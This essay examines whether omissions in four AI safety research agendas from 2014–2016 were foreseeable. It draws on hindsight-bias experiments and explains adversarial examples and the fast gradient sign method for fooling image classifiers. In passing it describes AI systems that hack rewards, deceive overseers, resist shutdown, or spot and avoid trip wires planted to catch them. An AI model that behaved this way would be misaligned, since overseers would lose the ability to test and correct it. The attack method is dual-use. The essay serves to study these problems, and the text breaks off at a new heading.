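# Were the gaps in the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016 foreseeable? The evidence of critics and warnings at the time

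## Which documents are being judged, and what did they leave out?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, especially harm their designers did not intend. Between December 2014 and July 2016, researchers published four agendas, documents listing problems the field should work on. The four had some standing, since *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cited all of them among the taxonomies and problem definitions it built on.

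Later readers have found large gaps in these agendas. The dispute is over whether the gaps were foreseeable, meaning that a competent and informed person could have identified the missing concerns from what was public at the time. Settling it requires an exact account of what the agendas contain, because they include some concerns that people remember as missing.

The debate draws on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that all four agendas cite. The charity evaluator GiveWell summarizes the book's argument on its page *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The step from high-level machine intelligence to AI much more intelligent than humans could happen very quickly. It could produce an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests, and humanity could die out as a result. The book is not an agenda, so this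 section does not assess its omissions.

A few technical terms recur. Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To recognise cats, for example, a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. The objective function is the formula that scores the program's answers or behaviour, and training adjusts the program to improve that score. In reinforcement learning, the program (the "agent") acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns over many attempts which actions bring more of a numerical reward. Distributional shift is a mismatch between the examples a system learned from and the situations it meets in use.

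### The four agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released the earliest agenda on 23 December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three questions about machines smarter than humans. How can one build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given? How can one specify good goals formally? And how can one ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, given that the first version will contain mistakes?

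They derive six topics from these questions, and four of the six concern reliable reasoning:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent that is itself a part of the physical world should learn about that world and hold goals about it.
- Decision theory: what "the best available action" means. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning recommends defection, although the two copies are bound to choose alike.
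- Logical uncertainty: how to reason when one knows the facts but lacks the computing time to draw all their consequences.
- Vingean reflection (after the writer Vernor Vinge): how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance.
- Error tolerance: how to build agents that accept correction and shutdown and have no incentive to deceive their operators.
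- Value learning: how a system could learn what its operators want from examples, when nobody can write it all down.

Very little of this concerns machine learning as people practised it in 2014. In July 2016 MIRI retitled the document *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) to distinguish it from a second agenda. Its rules for selecting topics appear near the front. A topic had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could make progress on it immediately, and uncrowded, meaning that nobody else was likely to solve it in the normal course of AI research. It also had to help with building aligned systems in particular and be something that humans could not safely delegate to machines. These rules matter for any verdict on the omissions because the second rule deliberately excludes important subjects.

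*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) is a much broader agenda. It grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI and accompanied a Future of Life Institute open letter of the same title, which more than 8,000 people signed. *AI Magazine* published the full text on 31 December 2015. The agenda has a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term part opens with economics: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how that will affect wages, whether a basic income would help, and whether GDP still measures anything useful in a heavily automated economy. Law and ethics come next, with liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists.

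Russell and colleagues turn to computer science only after that, and they divide it into four areas. Verification is about whether the engineers built the system right, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Security is about manipulation by outsiders. Control is about whether humans can still repair a system that turns out wrong. In the long-term part, they return to the same four areas with far more capable machines in mind, and discuss systems that rewrite themselves, systems that seize their own reward signal, "containers" for untrusted AI, and machines that would resist being switched off.

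The price of this breadth is depth. Privacy gets one short paragraph of questions, and the labour market not much more.

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016 (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper focuses narrowly on accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. The researchers thought talk of superintelligence tended to become needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems on which people could run experiments straight away. They group their five problems by cause and illustrate each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

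In the first group, the designer has written down the wrong objective function. The robot may then cause negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase to take the quickest route. Or it may engage in reward hacking, scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its vision. In the second group, which concerns scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can ask the owners only occasionally.

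The third group, failures in learning, contains two problems. The first is safe exploration, which means trying things out without disaster (the robot may experiment with mopping but should not put a wet mop into a socket). The second is robustness to distributional shift. Let p₀ be the probability distribution of the training data and p* that of the data in use. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on p* and can detect when it is performing badly. One remedy assumes that the right answer y depends on the input x in the same way in both settings, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). One can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The weights become very unreliable unless the two distributions are close together. Nobody can test the assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so the method can fail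 without warning.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, is the last of the four documents and surveys eight topics. MIRI announced it on 27 July 2016, and wrote in *New paper* (2016) that it would from then on split its time about equally between these topics and the 2014 agenda. The new topics were meant for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from the machine learning of the time.

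Three of the eight topics tie the machine's decisions to human judgment. Inductive ambiguity identification would have a system notice when its training data do not settle a case, and ask a human. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Robust human imitation would have a system do what a trusted person would do. Informed oversight deals with work that is hard to judge from outside. For example, a system told to write a novel might plagiarise one, and the plagiarism may be easier to commit than to detect.

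The other five, for systems that act more on their own, are goals about the world rather than only about the system's sensors; conservative concepts, which leave out unusual cases; measures of impact; "mild" optimisation, which stops when the job is done well enough; and ways to remove the incentive to deceive operators or acquire resources.

These four documents are not independent of one another. MIRI published a chart matching its own topics to those of *Concrete Problems*, pairing impact measures with negative side effects and informed oversight with scalable oversight. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also supplied many of the first ideas for the list by Taylor and colleagues, who thank him for it. *Concrete Problems* in turn thanks Jessica Taylor and Daniel Dewey. So a concern missing from three agendas does not amount to three separate failures to notice it, because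 the researchers talked to each other and could easily have shared a blind spot or a division of labour.

### Three ways of leaving something out

An omission is a concern that an agenda does not propose to work on, even if the agenda mentions it. The texts contain three kinds of omission, and a critic who treats them as the same will get the history wrong.

A named exclusion is a concern that a paper mentions but expressly leaves outside its scope. The best examples are in the eighth section of *Concrete Problems*, where Amodei and colleagues list six "related problems", each with a one-line question and, in most cases, several references. Four of them are privacy (learning from sensitive data such as medical records), fairness (systems that discriminate), transparency (understanding what complicated systems are doing) and policy (the economic and social consequences of machine learning).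 The other two, security and abuse, are easy to confuse. A footnote explains that security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal trying to fool a face recognition program, while abuse concerns attacks that use a system, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" program to break into a website.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore did consider discrimination and misuse. Its introduction supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and its list of six related topics ends by calling research on all of them urgent and promising. Critics can still object that it separates accidents from these other topics, and the paper partly concedes this by saying that many of them overlap with accidents. Critics can also doubt how much six lines of questions contribute to a subject. But these objections are about the paper's priorities, and supporting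 them takes different evidence from showing a lack of foresight.

Soares and Fallenstein name two exclusions, and the first is easier to defend. They call program verification (mathematical proof that software does what its specification demands) absolutely crucial, but leave it out because a vibrant community already studies it. This follows the uncrowded rule and is hard to object to. In their section on value learning, they observe that operators with total control over a superintelligent system could put unprecedented power into the hands of a few. They then set the philosophical questions largely aside, remarking only that the designers of such systems will bear a responsibility of unprecedented scale. Apart from a reference to Bostrom's book, they don't identify a community already dealing with the problem.

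Russell and colleagues warn that their examples are by no means an exhaustive list, and Taylor and colleagues write much the same of their eight topics. These general disclaimers protect authors from the charge that they claimed completeness, but they name no specific omissions, so they cannot show that the authors had any particular concern in mind. Taylor and colleagues go a little further by sending readers to *Research Priorities* for near-term issues and for disciplines other than computer science.

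The second kind of omission is partial coverage, where a concern appears under another heading and usually in a smaller form. It is the easiest kind to overlook, because a reader can miss either the coverage or the gap. *Concrete Problems* treats research on classifiers that a slightly altered image can fool as one source of reward hacking, and the MIRI agenda by Taylor and colleagues treats it as an obstacle to conservative concepts. *Concrete Problems* leaves transparency to others, but the MIRI agenda, published a month later, surveys transparency techniques that might help an overseer. Russell and colleagues mention disparities of race, class and gender only as a possible effect of automation on incomes, and do not discuss programs that treat applicants or defendants unequally.

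The heading under which a problem is listed matters because it determines what sort of research follows. Amodei and colleagues foresee that a language model could produce offensive text while rating it harmless with high confidence. They list this under distributional shift, next to wrong medical diagnoses. The natural remedy under that heading is a model that detects unfamiliar input, and people who might deliberately provoke the model are left out. Similarly, they propose "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant on purpose to catch an agent that is trying to cheat, and add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it and do harm less conspicuously. This clearly states the worry that a system might behave well only where it expects a test, but it takes up one sentence, as a drawback of one proposed remedy among many.

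Some concerns are not mentioned at all. The agenda by Taylor and colleagues contains nothing on privacy, unemployment, discrimination or misuse. Its stated aim may explain why misuse is absent. Taylor and colleagues want systems whose behaviour matches the interests of the operators, and within that aim an operator with bad intentions is not a technical problem. This kind of omission is the hardest of the three to interpret, because readers can't tell from the text whether the writers never thought of a concern or thought of it and judged it to be somebody else's job.

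Soares and Fallenstein's agenda partly covers competition among AI developers in one version and omits it in another. The 2014 wording has one sentence on it, which says that if people learn to build powerful AI before they learn to align it, rival teams may have incentives to cut corners, and those incentives could be dangerous. The version with the later title replaces this with a general warning about powerful systems arriving before the tools to use them safely, and does not mention rival teams. A later comparison, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), finds a related gap in the same agenda, which does not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders at once. It adds that the law and ethics section of *Research Priorities* can be read as addressing that problem.

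The table below shows how each of the four agendas treats ten concerns that became important later. "Covered" means the agenda proposes work on the concern, and "named" means it mentions the concern but leaves it out of scope. "Partial" means part of the concern appears under another heading, and "silent" means the concern does not appear. The ten concerns were chosen with hindsight, since nobody in 2016 had this list to check against.

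A few cells are judgement calls. Russell and colleagues get "partial" for altered inputs because they want to prevent manipulation by outsiders, though they never mention fooled classifiers. Soares and Fallenstein insist on understanding why a system will behave well, but they get "silent" because they expect that understanding to come from theory and propose no way of looking inside a trained model. They get "partial" for competition because of the sentence about rival teams and their work on agents that play games against each other. They get "named" for sentient machines because of a footnote in the later version, where they add that aligned AI should not benefit humans at the expense of other sentient beings, including machines.

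| Concern | Soares and Fallenstein | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fool a trained model | silent | partial | partial | partial |
| Misuse by the people who control an AI system | named | covered | named | silent |
| Discrimination by automated decisions | silent | partial | named | silent |
| Privacy | silent | covered | named | silent |
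| Jobs and inequality | silent | covered | named | silent |
| Seeing how a trained model works inside | silent | silent | named | partial |
| Competition among AI systems or their developers | partial | partial | silent | silent |
| Offensive text from language models | silent | silent | partial | silent |
| Systems that deceive their overseers | covered | partial | partial | covered |
| Interests of sentient machines | named | silent | silent | silent |

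## How can a foreseeable omission be told from one that only looks obvious now?

Anyone who checks the agendas of 2014–2016 against a list of later problems already knows which problems turned out to matter. That knowledge leads to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject. A feeling that an omission was obvious is therefore poor evidence that it was foreseeable. A charge of neglect may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

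### Experiments on hindsight

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics, and the British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks.

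The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of the four groups read a false ending. The average estimates were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
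|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the sentence about the officers' caution scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, the one sentence in *Concrete Problems* about agents that recognise a trip wire can easily look important to someone who has since read about deceptive AI systems.

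Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to estimate how other students had answered without knowing the ending, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. A critic of the agendas faces roughly this second task.

The effect is well supported, though smaller and less consistent than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons.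 The third attempt also failed, but its published result has almost the same wording as that of Seda and colleagues, so the two failures may well rest on the same data.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found effects in between. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect of that size can change the judgment in close cases, but it is too small to explain away every claim that something was predictable.

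Judgments of blame are a closer parallel to the dispute over the agendas than judgments of probability, and *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested them on 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students heard a half-hour recording with slides about the city of Duluth and its new drawbridge. In winter the river froze and no ships came, so the question was whether the city should still pay an operator to watch the bridge and raise it if ice or debris built up underneath. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the expense made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

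Some students heard the case as a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator. Others heard it as a trial, after the city had chosen not to and a flood had damaged a bakery. The testimony was essentially the same in both. At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. After the flood, 29 of 51 (57%) said the city should have done so. The judge had warned about half of those 51 about hindsight and asked them to consider how else events might have gone. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of the students who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of the rest.

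The evidence in every version included a memorandum in which a civil engineer from the city's own disaster commission warned that ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The students at the planning meeting therefore had a dated, specific and correct warning, and three quarters of them still decided against an operator. But the memorandum also listed car accidents and boat collisions, and another witness testified that in 60 years the river had never risen to the height of the bridge. Finding a good warning in the files is therefore far from enough to show that the people who passed it over were foolish.

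The experiment shows that the two groups judged the river differently, but not which group judged it correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, which would be a bias of foresight. Critics of the agendas could fairly say that the researchers of 2016 had this bias.

### The levels of the bias, and what reduces it

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"). Foreseeability, in their usage, is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). In a dispute about research agendas, a scientist may wrongly recall having worried about a problem in 2015, a historian may tell the story in a way that makes the problem seem inevitable, and a reader may feel that he would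 have spotted the gap.

A person can show hindsight bias at one of these levels but not at another. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) gives the example of a crash on an icy road, which may seem unavoidable afterwards even to someone who doesn't think anyone could have predicted it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the outcome, but their memory of what they had expected shifted towards it.

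Roese and Vohs treat foreseeability as an impression, but whether an omission in the agendas was foreseeable depends on what was public at the time. People's impressions can be wrong about that in either direction. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had control over a bad result tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. The people who wrote the agendas fit the first role rather well, and their critics fit the second.

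Von der Beck found in two studies that a merely plausible conjecture about what had happened distorted people's judgment about as much as definite knowledge does. Some of the concerns that critics now find missing from the agendas, such as the interests of sentient machines, are still unsettled and rest on this kind of conjecture.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked before shows some promise. The method with the best record is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how an outcome that did not occur could have occurred. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians who knew the correct diagnosis first had to give a reason for each rival diagnosis. This reduced their bias but did not eliminate it.

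Imagining alternative outcomes can also backfire. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth alternative may conclude from the difficulty that the real outcome was bound to happen, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. People also seem to need to produce the reasons themselves. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest this as one reason their judge's instruction failed, since it only invited the students to imagine alternatives.

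Some studies suggest that hindsight bias shrinks when people are told to disregard the outcome. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 psychology students how likely a released prisoner was to offend again. The average rating was 57 out of 100 among students who weren't told the outcome and 78 among those who knew he had reoffended. It was 64 among students who knew this but were told to disregard it, since nobody could have known it at the time. Forensic professionals showed no significant bias, but with only 13 to 22 people in each of their groups, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, likewise found that estimates came back down when participants who knew the outcome were told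 to judge as they would have beforehand.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider the opposite may simply split the difference between the two possibilities. If so, the method makes judgments more moderate even when the moderate answer is wrong, as it is for the omissions that really were glaring.

### Why dates help, and where they stop helping

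A text written before an outcome cannot be shaped by knowledge of it. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a variety of events. Most of the later versions showed no hindsight bias, but articles on disasters did, and readers given biased articles became more biased themselves, even if they already knew about the event. This is a reason to rely on original documents rather than retrospective accounts in a dispute about failures. It also matters which version of a document is used, because MIRI's 2014 agenda lost its sentence about rival teams in revision.

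Patent law relies on dates in a similar way. An inventor can't patent something obvious, but many solutions look obvious to an examiner who has just read them in the application. Examiners therefore compare the invention with the prior art, which is roughly everything that was public before the filing date. If one earlier document describes the whole invention, the invention isn't new. If no document does, the examiner asks whether a person skilled in the field could have worked it out from the prior art at the time.

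Both inquiries have counterparts here. A critic's essay from 2015 that states the missing concern outright is like the earlier document that describes the whole invention. An argument that the agendas' authors could have combined two known results is like the inquiry into obviousness. It is much easier to get wrong, because anyone making the argument today knows which two results to pick out of thousands. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* lists patent evaluation among the practical problems that other disciplines have linked to the bias. An examiner who excludes documents written after a cut-off date still knows what was learned later.

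Negligence law, which determines when people must pay for accidental harm, has the same difficulty. Kamin and Rachlinski set out the American standard, a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A defendant who skipped a precaution is liable if its burden was less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). The court has to use the probability that the defendant should have used beforehand. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes the jurors' task as judging the situation as the defendant faced it at the time. It names a second distortion that interferes with this task, outcome bias, which is the assumption that people who cause accidents must have been careless.

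A court or a historian still has some reason to consider outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have failed to treat outcomes systematically as possible evidence about the quality of a decision. Fischhoff also accepts that someone who learns of another Gurkha victory may properly revise his view of how such wars go.

A calculation shows how much of the argument to concede. Suppose Duluth's engineers think the yearly risk of a flood is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. Their best estimate is 8%, below the 10% at which the operator pays for himself, so they reasonably save the money. Then a flood comes. Because a flood was seven times as probable under the higher figure, the chance that 14% is correct rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the best estimate rises to 12.5%. The city should now hire the operator, but the engineers could not have used what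 they learned from the flood a year earlier. An outsider who has no idea how they reached their 8% may still trust them less afterwards, and the argument is right to that extent. Outsiders can judge the reasoning behind the agendas more directly, because much of it was published.

Even in a perfect archive, a warning can look clearer than it did at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the Americans missed the signs of the Japanese attack on their fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes in his 1975 paper, she wrote that afterwards "a signal is always crystal clear", though before the event it is obscure and has several conflicting meanings. According to Fischhoff's introduction to *Hindsight bias*, a part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, hindsight led people to blame the naval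 commander, Admiral Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that were buried in noise.

Her argument applies fully to dated documents. A warning from 2015 was indeed written then, but the person who retrieves it from the archive leaves behind all the other warnings of that year. Readers in 2015 had no one to make that selection for them. A fair verdict also depends on how many equally good warnings never came true.

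### Four questions to put to a warning

Evidence that a gap was foreseeable comes in two forms, and the same questions can be used to assess both. Contemporaneous dissent is a public statement, made in the period, that an agenda or its assumptions were wrong or incomplete. A warning signal is an event or research result that pointed to a problem, whether or not anyone recognized it then.

1. Was the warning public before the agenda came out?
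2. Was it specific enough to act on?
3. Did it give a reason that proved right?
4. Could the authors have met it?

Private recollections can't settle the question about dates, because memory can be distorted. The question also has to be asked separately for each agenda. A warning from the summer of 2015 bears on the two agendas of 2016 but not on the original text by Soares and Fallenstein. Whether it bears on *Research Priorities* is less clear, because the open letter went out at the start of 2015 and the magazine text at the end.

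A warning is specific enough to show that an omission was foreseeable if a researcher who believed it would have known what to work on. The Duluth memorandum meets this standard because it named both the mechanism and the remedy. "AI will have unintended consequences" does not. It has come true many times, but the vaguer a warning is, the more later events will seem to fulfil it.

The third question openly relies on knowledge of the outcome, but this does no harm because that knowledge is used to judge the warning, not the agenda's authors. A prediction can come true for reasons its author never thought of, and people who rejected the stated reasons may have been right to do so. It also matters how much evidence supported the stated reason at the time, because a correct hunch gives other people little ground for changing their plans.

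On the last question, patent law would be too harsh a model, because it imagines a skilled person who knows all the relevant prior art, which nobody who writes a research agenda does. A better guide is evidence that the two sides were in contact, such as a citation, a name in the acknowledgements, a shared employer, a conference both attended or a published reply. Timing also matters, because authors can't be expected to absorb an article that appeared the week before their own.

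It also helps to consider the opposite by writing down, for each case, one or two reasons why an informed reader at the time might have expected that the concern would not matter.

In an invented case, some engineers publish an agenda in May 2015 on safe software for allocating nurses to hospital wards. It covers crashes, leaks of patient data and illegally long shifts. By 2019, nurses at several hospitals have begun to overstate how sick their patients are, because the program sends more staff to wards with sicker patients. Critics call the agenda's omission of this problem glaring and cite four warnings.

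- A newspaper columnist wrote in 2013 that such software would have effects nobody could imagine. Millions of people read the column, but it named no problem that anyone could study.
- An essayist predicted in 2014 that nurses would enter false data out of resentment of machines. They did enter false data, including nurses who liked the program. Engineers who had trusted the essay would have worked on morale.
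- In February 2015 a nurses' union reported from a trial ward that severity scores had risen by a third within weeks. It explained the incentive and proposed that hospitals audit a sample of scores. One of the engineers spoke at the conference where the union presented this.
- A blogger made the same argument in August 2015, and made it better, but by then the agenda had been out for three months.

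The union's report passes on all four questions, and the other three warnings fail on one each. A sensible reader could still have discounted the report, because patients are often sicker in winter and the engineers might have assumed that hospitals already checked the scores. The omission was foreseeable, but the evidence for that is this one good report.

Failing to find a published warning would prove less than finding one. Even if the union had published nothing, the engineers might have worked out the problem from what was generally known about incentives. But that argument deserves less weight because it depends on judging what was obvious at the time, and such judgments are prone to the same hindsight bias that patent examiners face.

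### Thinkable, foreseeable, foreseen, and worth putting first

People who say an agenda "should have seen" a problem may be making any of four claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

The weakest claim is that the concern was thinkable, meaning that somebody at the time could have had the idea. Nearly every later problem was thinkable in this sense, and novelists have often described such problems decades early, so a passage from an old science fiction story is only weak evidence that an omission was foreseeable.

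The concern was foreseeable if public evidence pointed to it, even if nobody drew the conclusion. The union's report establishes this in the hospital case, while the columnist's article falls far short of doing so.

"Foreseen" means that somebody did draw the conclusion, so the claim has to name who. The union foresaw the false scores, but only the engineers' own drafts, letters or replies could show whether they did too. In the real agendas, a named exclusion, such as privacy in *Concrete Problems*, is enough to show that the people who wrote the agenda foresaw the gap. If an agenda doesn't mention a topic, we can't tell from that alone whether they did.

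The strongest claim is that the concern should have had priority. In Judge Hand's formula, a warning bears on P, the probability of harm, and perhaps on L, the size of the loss. It rarely bears on B, the burden of prevention, which for a research agenda is mostly the other work that people would have had to drop. The hospital engineers might have believed the union's whole report and still have put leaks of patient data first. They might also have left false scores to hospital auditors, much as Soares and Fallenstein left program verification to others. So a critic who thinks an agenda had the wrong priorities needs to name the topic that should have had lower priority, and to judge both topics by what people knew about them when the agenda came out.

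## Did research on adversarial examples warn that learned systems could be fooled?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Research on these examples is probably the clearest warning from the period, because it consists of dated experiments with numerical results. The earliest of the main papers came out a year before the first agenda, and the latest came out in the same month as the last agenda.

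Nearly all the experiments used neural networks that recognise images. A neural network is a program built of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights) and adds up the results. Many of the experiments used pictures from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

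### A change too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with a picture x that a network f classified correctly. They looked for the smallest change r, measured by its length, that would make the network give some other label l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they used a numerical search to find a good approximation.

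The search succeeded for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label one ordinary photograph after another as an ostrich. The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. This was surprising, because a network that recognises photographs it has never seen before might be expected to cope with one that differs invisibly from a photograph it gets right.

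Random noise is far less harmful than deliberate changes. On MNIST, the researchers added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The researchers also tested whether the weakness was specific to one network. They trained separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training images, then showed the second network digits altered to fool the first. It got 5.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. That effect was small, but when they enlarged the alterations by more than half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for the same amount of noise. So some of the same alterations could fool networks that had no training images in common.

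Szegedy and colleagues could not explain this. They suggested that the fooling images might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. An ordinary test would then almost never include one, even though almost every test image had one close to it.

### Why small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the sum the most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change adds ε times the size of the input's weight, so if the average size of a weight is m, the sum rises by ε × m × n.

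With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the output shifts by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, although no single input changes by more than 0.01. If the model answers "cat" when the output is above zero and "dog" when it is below, this shift changes the answer from "dog" to "cat" whenever the original output was between −5 and zero.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The gap between the effects of deliberate and random changes widens as inputs are added. With 100,000 inputs, about half as many as in a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the deliberate change shifts the output by 500 and the random one by about 1.6. This is why a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail on a deliberate change too small to see.

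Neural networks aren't simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because linear systems are easier to train. Their method of attack follows from that idea. Let J be the cost, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the cost rises as each input increases. For a small change η, the new cost is approximately

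J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J

The last term is a weighted sum again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best choice is the same as before: move every input by ε in the direction that raises the cost. The altered picture is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J)

This technique, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the long search used in 2013 with one gradient calculation, which standard training software can already do.

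It worked on every kind of model they reported. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 (which leaves the digits legible), a type of network that normally misread about 1% of digits misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%.

The linear explanation also accounts for the shared blind spots, because networks that learn the same task should end up with similar weights, so a change that hurts one will tend to hurt the others. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by showing one network's adversarial examples to a much simpler model. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers admitted that their hypothesis didn't cover every shared mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a rival explanation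 from 2019, in which Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the weakness comes from the data, because networks of any architecture pick up fragile patterns in the training images. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) complicates both accounts. It averaged the alterations that several networks produced for the same image and found shapes that people could recognise, such as a frog.

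The paper also tested remedies, with mostly discouraging results. Adversarial training, which teaches the network the right answers to adversarial examples generated during training, cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes still averaged 81.4%. Combining twelve networks barely helped, with an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. An older type of model, the radial basis function network, was often wrong on altered digits, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged only 1.2%. However, such models generalise poorly, and the researchers struggled to train deeper versions.

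"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that models that are easy to train are easy to fool, and that one might conclude that the model families in general use were "intrinsically flawed".

### Confident answers about nothing

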